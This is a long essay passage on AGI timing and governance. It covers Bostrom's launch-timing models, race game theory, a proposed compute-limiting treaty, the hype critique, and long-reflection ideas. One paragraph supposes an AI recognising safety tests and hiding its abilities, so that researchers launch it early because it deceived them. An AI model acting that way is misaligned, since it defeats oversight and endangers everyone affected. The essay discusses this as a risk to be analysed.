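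If life after AGI would be much better as well as longer, a higher discount rate can shorten the wait rather than lengthen it, because impatient people don't want to put off the better life. When post-AGI years are twice as good, the wait at 10 per cent annual progress is 6.7 years with a 3 per cent discount rate and 5.7 years with a 5 per cent rate. If people are also somewhat averse to risk, so that each further year of life is worth a little less than the one before, the wait at the 3 per cent rate rises to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still 20.6 per cent.

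Averages also hide conflicts between people's interests. In the worked example, an immediate launch would be best for someone with five years to live, while a delay of about 13 years would be best for someone with 60 years left. People whose lives are poor or painful likewise have less to lose. Bostrom therefore thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, favors an earlier launch.

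One argument for a longer wait is that a person who reaches 70 has had a full life, and the young have a stronger claim to reach the same age. Bostrom answers that old age seems a good time to die only because it now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to change. He adds that most old people want to go on living even now. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up no more than a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

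### Why the pause should come late

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, but before its makers deploy it widely, researchers can examine the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

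In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and research removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until then. When AGI arrives, that rate jumps to 70 per cent a year for nearly four months, then drops to 25 per cent for the following year. It then returns to 5 per cent and eventually falls to 2 per cent. If the starting risk is 50 per cent, the best pause after AGI arrives lasts 1.3 years, until the period of fast progress ends.

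If developers could also reach AGI sooner, the best course for people alive today, on these assumptions, would be to skip the five years entirely and then pause for the same 1.3 years once AGI exists. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause comes after AGI because a year of waiting adds more safety then than it would before.

In this scenario, hurrying to AGI still raises the risk at launch, from about 20 per cent for developers who take the full five years to about 26 per cent for those who skip them. The faster route comes out ahead only because fewer people die before AGI arrives and the survivors reach a better life sooner. The windfall is also an assumption, since Bostrom chose the rates to illustrate the idea. If studying a finished AGI turned out to be no more productive than studying its predecessors, there would be much less reason to hurry.

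Researchers would also need tests that reveal how dangerous the system is. In a further version of the model, they run a series of tests, and the system fails each one with a probability equal to its actual risk. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. If a system recognised the tests and hid its abilities, as Häggström fears, its results would no longer reflect its risk, and the researchers might launch early because it had deceived them.

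A late pause carries another risk, because a lab that stops adding capabilities still has dangerous systems that can do harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this by separating the remaining hazard of further development from the hazard of standing still. A month's delay is worthwhile only if that month's research reduces the hazard of later development by more than the hazard of waiting. Growing computing power complicates the comparison, because a lab that has waited can move faster when it resumes.

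Bostrom has a similar worry about government-imposed pauses. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, development could jump when it ends. Work could also move to less careful developers or into military programmes, and a temporary halt could become permanent. He finds it more attractive for the leading developer to pause voluntarily and use its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a rival catches up.

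But Bostrom puts any current lead at a few months, while the pause in the scenario above lasts more than a year, so the developer would need its rivals to stop too. He suggests that closely matched American and Chinese projects might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, since nobody controls the date of AGI and attempts to change it have other effects.

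### Future generations

On an impersonal view, the most serious omission from these calculations is everyone not yet born. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined that people discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and when they die human history ends. He asked whether this would be bad, and whether those people would have acted wrongly.

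Their choice would be a great success by Bostrom's calculation, because everyone alive at the time gains. Many people would still think something had gone badly wrong. Superintelligence offers a worse bargain, since history might end without anyone getting the thousand years.

Person-affecting views have a serious rationale, since nobody loses anything by never existing. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley (2024) explains that these views typically imply that, other things being equal, nobody is ever required to create extra people. He then uses cases of fission, in which one person divides into two, to argue that person-affecting views either face versions of the same problems as impersonal views or are less person-affecting than they seemed.

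A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, by the same analysis, earlier generations should have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom's rule excludes the faintest hopes, because it requires at least a 3 per cent chance of success, but that threshold is low. Under this rule, any generation with a 3 per cent chance of living for 1,400 years could have risked humanity's whole future for it, and if several had done so, we would almost certainly not be here.

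Bostrom had told an earlier commenter that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, and so is worth working out separately. Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that this lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while still promoting them, and that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis and postpone the other. Philosophers often examine one principle at a time, and readers can learn from this if they keep the limit in mind. Häggström's complaint applies more strongly to the paper's conclusions, which include a slogan about how fast to go.

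### A gamble for everyone and a certain loss for some

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the share of the population a launch is expected to kill. A 50 per cent chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of half the population. One reader applied this to an extreme case. If the now-or-never rule favours a launch with nearly a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, it equally favours killing nearly 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous.

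The reader then pointed out that the gamble seems even worse if future generations count at all. If half the population dies for certain, the other half can rebuild and have children, whereas the gamble carries a 50 per cent chance that nobody will be left to do so. Someone who would never agree to kill half of humanity to benefit the other half therefore needs a reason to accept the gamble.

Bostrom has offered two reasons for treating a risk of death differently from certain deaths. Killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. If some people were certain to die, the population would also be divided into those who die and those who live for centuries, and some egalitarians object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand.

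Equality does count in favour of the gamble, since everyone shares the same fate. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die seems weaker here, because it fits a government that declines to ban AI research better than a company that launches a system it believes has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. Neither reason accounts for the chance that there will be no future generations, which the person-affecting view excludes by design.

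### What people want besides more years

People also care about things that a sum of their own life-years leaves out. Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mentioned wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in a world one understands. Häggström suspects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, most would reject even 1 per cent and question your sanity. (He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.)

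Bostrom argues that concern for others largely cancels out. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers. People may also want to live in a world they understand, but Bostrom replies that most already can't explain the devices and institutions they depend on, and that AI could help by explaining them better. He concedes that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he has put off.

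That concession matters because few people want humanity to end, so the wish for it to continue is not cancelled out by an opposing one. The wish does not have to be strong to make a difference. In the worked example, someone willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations could support a wait of about 20 years, which would lower the risk at launch from 19 per cent to about 7 per cent. Bostrom's short delays are therefore best for people who place almost no value on what happens after them, and there may not be many of them.

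### When long delays are worth it

Bostrom is well known for the opposite emphasis. He summarises his 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, as showing that on the impersonal view even very long delays in technological development can be best in theory if they lower existential risk. A delay uses up only a small part of a very long future, while extinction destroys all that remains. Suppose humanity could flourish for 100 million years. A delay of 1,000 years would use up a hundred-thousandth of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one chance in 100,000.

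By 2013 he was making the point even more strongly. Häggström quotes him as claiming that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. In an earlier book, Häggström had warned politicians against taking that claim literally as a guide to policy. Häggström now fears they will take the 2026 paper the same way, although it points in nearly the opposite direction.

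The impersonal view does not favour waiting forever, because humanity might destroy itself in some other way first. We can adapt the stopping rule for individual lives to show this if we replace the yearly chance that a person dies with the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct from other causes, and assume that a successful launch would remove those dangers. If that yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, and the risk from AGI again starts at 50 per cent and falls at 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is after about 39 years, when the risk has fallen to 1 per cent. People concerned only with their own life-years would have launched about 30 years earlier, at a risk of 19 per cent, even if they agreed about how dangerous AGI is and how fast safety research reduces the risk.

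## Objections to the question itself: inevitability, competition and hype

These calculations of when to launch AGI assume that somebody can choose the date. Some people doubt this because they think nobody controls how technology develops. Others accept that one country or company could hold back, but expect a rival to build AGI instead. Critics of the industry regard AGI as a sales pitch and think that debating whether to build it helps the companies sell it.

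### Whether technology escapes choice

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that once people compare methods by efficiency, they hardly choose between them any more. He used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, in offices and armies as much as in factories. A firm that prefers a slower method loses business to one that doesn't, so the faster method spreads whether or not anyone wanted the society that comes with it. If he is right, AGI may arrive without anyone deciding to build it, as the combined result of companies and ministries each adopting the next more efficient system.

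*Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, calls the common reading of Ellul as a fatalist superficial and finds "a message of freedom and hope" in his wider work. If people can resist the pressure he describes once they notice it, that is a good reason to ask whether to build AGI. His account also fits the everyday use of AI better than the building of frontier models. Thousands of offices can drift into using a chatbot, but only a handful of companies can afford the largest training runs, and somebody at each company has to approve them.

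In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) describes strong technological determinism as the claims that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition of how its members live and that changes in technology are the most important source of social change. Critics reply that nobody can isolate technology as the main cause, since societies also shape their tools, and that a new device creates options without forcing anyone to take them. Winner thinks these replies dismiss the subject too quickly. But even if both determinist claims were true, they concern how a technology affects a society that has it and don't imply that any particular technology has to exist.

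Winner thinks people in modern societies start things without knowing where they will lead, expect the surprises to be mostly good, and call the result progress. He calls this "a voluntary determinism", because nobody forces people to proceed this way and they resent anyone who asks to know the outcome in advance. He also uses the phrase "technological imperative" to mean that a technology works only if people rearrange their surroundings to suit it, a narrower sense than the general attitude that people ought to build whatever they can. A society that relies on electrical appliances has to build power stations, and one that relies on cars has to supply roads, fuel and mechanics.

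AGI development already requires chips, data centres and electricity, and everyone who invests in them has a reason to continue. In Winner's account, though, such requirements follow only "once the original choice has been made". They make the choice harder to reverse, which is a reason to think about it early, as Jonas also advised.

Bostrom (2009) makes the most careful argument for inevitability in *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions can change which capabilities come first, but progress elsewhere makes the neglected ones easier to develop, until "even a tiny effort will succeed". For the same reason, a ban on AGI would become easier to break as chips and algorithms improved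 for other purposes.

Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some possible technology might be too difficult ever to develop, or people might never develop something they could, even though research in general continues. A lasting ban on AGI would be an example of the second. The conjecture therefore can't prove that such a ban would fail, because anyone who accepts the conjecture has already assumed that no such ban will last.

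Bostrom says that even if the conjecture is true, the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and cultures in place at the time. Obtaining a capability doesn't mean that anyone will use it. So "someone will build AGI eventually" is a much weaker claim than "we must build it now". Someone could be certain that AGI will exist by 2150 and still want to wait several decades for safer methods.

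The claim that AGI is inevitable also leaves open who should build it. "Someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse for a guard who takes a bribe, even if the other guards are corrupt. The excuse is stronger if refusing would change nothing, but that is rarely true of a company or country developing AGI, because one more competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. How much a refusal changes depends on how rivals respond.

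### If we hold back, a rival builds

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The American Enterprise Institute cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The argument has force because, if a less careful rival will build AGI anyway, a careful country that abstains gives up its influence and may not make anyone safer.

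An invented example shows when the argument works. Two countries must each decide whether to build AGI or hold back. If only one builds, it gets a prize worth 10 and the other gets nothing. If both build, each has an even chance of getting there first, so the prize is worth 5 to each on average. If both hold back, each gets 4 from the safer technology they still have. In a catastrophe, each country loses 100, even if it had no part in causing it.

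Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if one country builds AGI, and let *d* be the extra chance from hurrying if both do. If the rival holds back, building is worth 10 − 100*r* and holding back is worth 4. Building is therefore the better choice only if *r* is below 6 per cent.

If a rival builds, holding back is worth −100*r*, because the country faces the rival's risk *r* anyway. Joining in is worth 5 − 100(*r* + *d*). The *r* terms cancel, so joining is better whenever *d*, the risk it adds, is below 5 percentage points. A country that thought its rival was running a 30 per cent risk of killing everyone would still do better by joining if that added only two points. Warnings about the danger can therefore fail to persuade a country to leave a race, even when they would have persuaded it not to start one.

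The table gives the value of each outcome to one country for different beliefs about risk.

| Risk if one builds | Extra risk if both build | Both hold back | Build alone | Hold back alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 points | 4 | 7 | −3 | 0 |
| 10% | 2 points | 4 | 0 | −10 | −7 |
| 3% | 6 points | 4 | 7 | −3 | −4 |
| 10% | 6 points | 4 | 0 | −10 | −11 |

With a 3 per cent risk and two extra points, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get 0, although both could have had 4. A promise to hold back is worth little here, because each country would gain by breaking it.

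If the two countries believe the risk is 10 per cent, with the same two extra points, they have a coordination problem. Each prefers to hold back if the other does and to build if the other builds, so both outcomes are stable. Each should hold back as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is building is below four in seven, or about 57 per cent. If the risk of building alone were 7 per cent instead of 10, that threshold would fall to 25 per cent, so each would need to be much more confident that its rival was holding back.

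If joining a race adds six percentage points of risk, a country does best to stay out once its rival has started. At a basic risk of 3 per cent, each country would like to be the one that builds, and the first to commit can deter the other. At 10 per cent, neither has any reason to build. The problem disappears if the total risk with both building is below 1 per cent, because both would then do better by building than by both holding back.

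The countries may disagree about the risk. Suppose one puts it at 3 per cent and the other at 10, and both expect a second builder to add two percentage points. The optimistic country builds whatever the other does. The pessimistic one would have preferred that nobody build, but it then joins in, so a single optimist can start the race.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a real race to superintelligence would be a coordination problem, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, a state sees a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence, threatening human survival. They add that racing makes strategic sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is also when the dangers of war and of losing control are greatest. Their argument is persuasive for a government that shares their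 estimate of the risk, but a government that puts the risk at 2 or 3 per cent could accept their reasoning and still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Roussel and colleagues develop a fuller model, in which one state may be ahead of the other and nobody is sure what it takes to build superintelligence. They assume that winning by racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little technical uncertainty, a mutual pause is stable in the model if a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, a state should pause whatever its rival does. Most people would think extinction more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so if governments believed the 15 per cent figure and behaved as the model assumes, they would already have stopped.

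The model also implies, contrary to the usual picture, that a state with a clear lead can have less reason to race than the state behind it. Over a range of costs, the leader does best to pause because it will probably win anyway, while the state behind does best to cut corners. The American Enterprise Institute warns that a leader who stops could let a follower catch up. That fear is justified in this range, but the leader still does better to pause.

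There are reasons to discount the results. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Its "pause" is also more attractive than a real ban would be, because a state that pauses can still win the race, and without risk. Pausing in the model means building slowly and safely, while an open-ended ban would mean giving up the prize, perhaps for good. The paper also acknowledges that states aren't single decision-makers, and that a president who faces an election within four years may neglect the nation's long-term interest.

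It isn't clear that both superpowers are racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) disputes the belief that a race is inevitable and finds that "only Washington" appears to be promoting one so far. Alibaba's plan is some evidence that China is racing too, although a company's ambitions aren't government policy. In a coordination problem, a mistake about this could be very harmful, because a country that wrongly believes its rival is building AGI will start to build it, which gives the rival a real reason to follow.

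### A draft treaty and what it would cost

A treaty could change what each side expects. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published the text of a proposed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

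The draft sets its limits by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans new training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, four times the maximum allowed for a new run. People could keep using existing models, but any further training of them would have to stay below 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

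Verification relies on large models needing thousands of specialised chips, which only a few manufacturers can make. Intelligence agencies and police would locate the existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuing physical access. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed would take about four years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so cheating with a small unmonitored cluster would be very slow.

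Limits on computing power aren't enough, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations would match one of 10<sup>24</sup> today, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Their draft therefore bans research that advances general AI, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars. They think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

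Enforcement would start with export controls and sanctions, but members could go further to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a forbidden project. The United States and China would each have a veto. The restrictions could end once alignment researchers had built a record of solving problems over several years and experts agreed that their methods worked.

In the coordination version of the example, verification would be most of what a treaty needs, since each country wants to hold back if it can be sure the other will. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country gains 3 by cheating even when it trusts its rival. If inspectors had an even chance of catching it and it kept the gain either way, the penalty would have to exceed 6 to deter cheating. Penalties of that size are hard to impose on a nuclear power. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start the kind of war the treaty is partly meant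 to prevent.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track chips and question researchers, but reply that an aligned superintelligence might leave control of the world with between one and ten people, which would be a far greater danger to freedom. That is a good reply if superintelligence is otherwise likely to arrive soon, but if it is decades away regardless, the surveillance would have very little benefit.

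They also concede that no government had the political will to adopt the draft, and that delay would weaken it. The draft is meant to stop development before any system can do much of the work of AI research, because after that inspectors would have to control what existing models do as well as the training of new ones. OpenAI's agents now do some of this work, so part of the time the draft relied on has passed.

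### Whether talk of AGI serves the companies

If AGI is largely an invention of the people selling it, then a treaty against it may only add to its prestige. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes the most developed form of this argument. It describes deep hype as a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite date. No result can refute such a promise, so funding continues, whereas ordinary hype ends when a product disappoints. The promise of insulin was narrow enough to fail visibly, but AGI has no agreed definition, so its promoters can always revise what they are promising.

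He argues that these visions persuade people because they come from scientists and engineers, so people mistake them for forecasts. They make one future seem unavoidable, regulation seem obsolete, and private companies seem like the natural guardians of humanity's fate. Investors benefit from this, and warnings of extinction can benefit them as much as promises of abundance, since both imply that the product is immensely powerful.

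Other critics object to what the debate leaves out. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their colleagues replied that the letter focused on imaginary minds and neglected how companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. Legislators have limited time, so hearings about superintelligence leave less of it for automated decisions on welfare or policing.

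The hype critique gives people a reason to distrust what companies say about their own products, but it doesn't show that the claims are false, because a company can profit from a true statement. Many people who warn about AGI have no product to sell. Belsunces Gonçalves associates AGI with longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, and with opponents of democratic regulation. But Scher and colleagues, who worry mainly about extinction, want governments to ban the companies' central project and inspect their data centres.

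Recent progress in general systems has also weakened his suggestion that AGI may not be technically feasible. The vagueness of the term "AGI" remains a problem for lawmakers. The draft treaty partly avoids this problem by counting operations, which an inspector can check without defining intelligence.

In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI didn't make people less concerned about its immediate harms. Participants remained more worried about those harms than about existential risk. The experiments measured only public attitudes, so existential risk could still crowd out immediate harms in how legislators use their time or how foundations spend their money.

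Some of the same measures would help with both biased decisions and the risk of extinction, such as rules that give inspectors access to data centres or make companies report what their systems do. If the hype critics are right that companies present AGI as unavoidable to escape regulation, asking whether anyone should build it is also a way of rejecting the companies' claim.

### Technologies that people have refused

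Scientists and governments have held back from several technologies that were possible or soon would be. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding genes from tumour-causing viruses. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced most of the halt with safety precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments.

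The researchers gave up only some months of work, but they did so despite a strong scientific incentive and a growing commercial one. Genentech, a company founded to exploit the technique, was making human insulin in bacteria by 1978. From 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) enforced the precautions as a condition of its grants, then relaxed them within a few years as the dangers came to seem smaller. AGI resembles this case in that some of the people building it raised the alarm. But the NIH funded much of the research and could withdraw the money, while no single funder has that power over AI companies, including those that paused some of their work in 2026.

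Human reproductive cloning has remained off limits for much longer. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries made it a crime to clone a person. The United States withheld public money but never passed a federal ban. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, even though Chinese scientists reported cloning monkeys in 2018. This is an exception to the idea that people always use what they can develop. But countries gave up little by refusing human cloning, since infertile couples usually have other ways to have children and most cloned animal embryos die before birth. Refusing also didn't make a country fall behind its rivals in wealth or military power.

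The restraint on editing human embryos broke down sooner. In 2015, an international summit of scientists called it irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos before the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Parents who carry serious genetic diseases have a stronger motive for embryo editing than anyone has for cloning, although they can often screen embryos instead. By 2025, American start-ups were raising money to develop the technique.

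One scientist with a small team was enough to break that agreement. He created a few edited children, and other scientists could still decide not to follow him. If a single violation produced an uncontrollable superintelligence, there might be no chance to punish the violator or restore the rule. However, a data centre with tens of thousands of chips is much harder to hide than a fertility clinic.

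Mirror life is the closest parallel to AGI in the kind of danger it poses. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems might not recognise it and predators might not be able to eat it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism could cause lethal infections across many species. They recommended that nobody try to make one unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up that research.

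The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria placed the burden of proof on the builders, as Häggström wants to do for AGI. At the time, a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. In the two years since, restraint has depended mainly on researchers and their funders. They have given up fairly little, because most of the expected medical benefits come from mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living cell. Aguirre similarly claims that narrow AI tools could provide most of the benefits expected from AGI, but a company that gave up general systems would lose a product that millions of people already pay for. So far, the agreement on mirror life shows that scientists can stop early when little money is at stake.

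None of these cases involved a major military advantage, which is central to the argument about rivals, so the history of biological weapons is a better guide. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for nearly two decades. Many of the programme's laboratories passed as civilian pharmaceutical plants. The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space, so an AGI treaty would be easier to verify, at least until better algorithms make it possible to build AGI in smaller ones.

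## The case for keeping the future open while we reflect

A treaty or a ban can stop people from building something without settling what would be worth building. Bostrom's calculations assume that the purpose of AGI is longer and better lives. Another view is that nobody yet knows the best use of such power, so humanity should protect its ability to find out by avoiding steps it can't reverse and giving itself time to think.

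The best-known defenders of this position are the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls his historical pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" contentious. The worry about AGI doesn't depend on that pattern. Past rulers died, and they relied on soldiers and officials who could desert them. A regime with an army and civil service of obedient AI systems might last much longer than any before it.

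### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. People first reach existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. In the second stage, the long reflection, they spend a long time working out what they should aim for and put off anything that could permanently fix the shape of the future, such as settling other star systems. They try to achieve humanity's full potential only in the third stage. Ord asks them to be confident enough about the broad shape of their aims before each irreversible step, but not to finish moral philosophy first.

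MacAskill described a more ambitious version in 2018, in interviews that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*. He imagined ten billion people, far more intelligent and knowledgeable than us, spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. He argued that even the most thoughtful people of the past were confident of terrible things, as when Aristotle, who was morally serious, defended slavery, and that we are probably making mistakes just as bad. EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists other proposed lengths, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the million years MacAskill suggested in another interview.

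A 10,000-year delay could be worthwhile on the impersonal view, for the reason Bostrom gave in *Astronomical Waste*, but on the person-affecting view it is far too long to wait for anything that might save people alive today. MacAskill's version doesn't make them wait for better medicine, though, because he assumes that people will already have powerful AI and know how to control it. AI systems could run the economy and supply new moral arguments while humans continued to judge what is right. AGI could therefore be built before this reflection, which would postpone decisions about how to use it.

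The period of reflection would end when people agreed on a common aim. If some disagreements proved permanent, people could compromise, with part of civilisation devoted to art and ordinary flourishing and another part to pure bliss. MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it, since that would close off the other options.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had proposed giving an AI a larger role. Under his coherent extrapolated volition (2004), an AI would work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed. Unlike in the long reflection, nobody would have to spend thousands of years reflecting, because the AI would predict where reflection would lead. But people couldn't check the prediction without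 doing the reflecting themselves. The AI's designers would also have to decide whose wishes to include and how to improve them, and those decisions could determine the answer.

### Viatopia

MacAskill has since proposed a broader goal, which he calls viatopia. His Forethought essay *Viatopia* (January 2026) defines it as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The word means "by way of this place". He thinks people can identify a good position for humanity to be in without knowing its destination, just as lost walkers can see the sense in climbing to higher ground before they know where they should end up.

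Utopians decide what an ideal society looks like and aim for it. MacAskill objects that past utopias look horrible to us, and that our descendants would probably say the same about ours. The opposite approach is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and Kevin Kelly called protopianism. MacAskill sees much to like in it but thinks it will fail when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once, because it offers no way to rank them. People would then have to choose, for example, between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser and safer.

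MacAskill bases his account of what a viatopia needs on John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want. A society might have primary goods too, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, including open options, people willing to examine their values, and debates that better arguments tend to win. He describes the list as provisional.

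The long reflection is one way to meet these conditions, but a viatopia wouldn't need a single worldwide debate or a general pause. It might consist of many communities that try different ways of life and learn from one another, as long as none could take over the rest.

The concept of viatopia doesn't yet settle whether to speed AI up or slow it down, the choice MacAskill uses to argue against piecemeal reform. His list includes abundance and technological capability, which favour speeding up, but also low risk and open options, which favour slowing down. He also wants viatopian institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which is a mild form of lock-in. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) is more definite. It lists slowing the intelligence explosion that recursive self-improvement could cause as one way to keep options open, and also suggests making commitments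 that are explicitly temporary.

### How small errors could cost most of the future

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that even a rich, free and peaceful future could lack most of the value that humanity could have achieved. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free, war has ended and nature has recovered. If they are right, there is reason for caution even if we expect such a future.

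*Better Futures* measures value on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. A future is worth 0.3 if getting it for certain is as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. MacAskill gives an example in which the chance of survival is 80 per cent and a surviving future is worth 0.1. Removing all risk of extinction would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, to expected value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much.

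A future in which humanity survives could still be worth very little, because its value could be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If so, moderate errors on several factors would multiply into a large loss. The table gives the value of a future that does equally well on every factor.

| Number of factors | Each at 0.95 | Each at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
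| 5 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.0000000002 |

A single severe failure does even more damage. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, six factors average 0.78, but one is only 0.03, so the product is about 0.02. In another, five factors each take an independent random value between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03, and the chance of a future worth more than 0.5 is less than one in a thousand.

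The multiplication matters less than it seems to. The result depends more on how much value one flaw would remove if everything else were perfect. In the 0.8 column, each flaw alone would remove a fifth of all achievable value. Five such flaws leave 0.33 of that value if we multiply, and nothing if we add up the losses. If each flaw removed only 4 per cent, five would leave about 0.8 by either method. The argument therefore needs evidence that single, easily missed flaws would remove a large share of achievable value.

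Moorhouse and MacAskill describe several mistakes that could make the future much worse. A society might own vast numbers of digital minds and treat them as software, or it might give them votes and lose control to them. It might also fill the future with blissful beings who have no friendships or knowledge. That would be close to ideal if only experience matters, but close to worthless if friendship and knowledge matter too. Today the main theories of wellbeing mostly agree about how to help people, because health and money are useful under all of them. The theories would disagree more once people could design minds to fit one of them exactly. These examples make large losses plausible, although each assumes that people will keep making the same mistake.

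Multiplication would also give a future of happy, free people who were all alike a total score of zero, because it lacks diversity. That would make it no better than extinction, which is hard to believe. A future with no happiness at all might be no better than extinction, so some factors probably multiply while others add. A product of positive numbers also can't represent a future worse than extinction.

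The assumption that the factors are independent may matter most. A society that reasons well about animals would probably reason better about digital minds too. If the five random factors were always equal, the average future would be worth 0.17 instead of 0.03, and the chance of a future worth more than 0.5 would rise from under one in a thousand to about 13 per cent. Correlation between the factors improves the prospects, but it also supports viatopia, since good collective reasoning could improve every factor at once.

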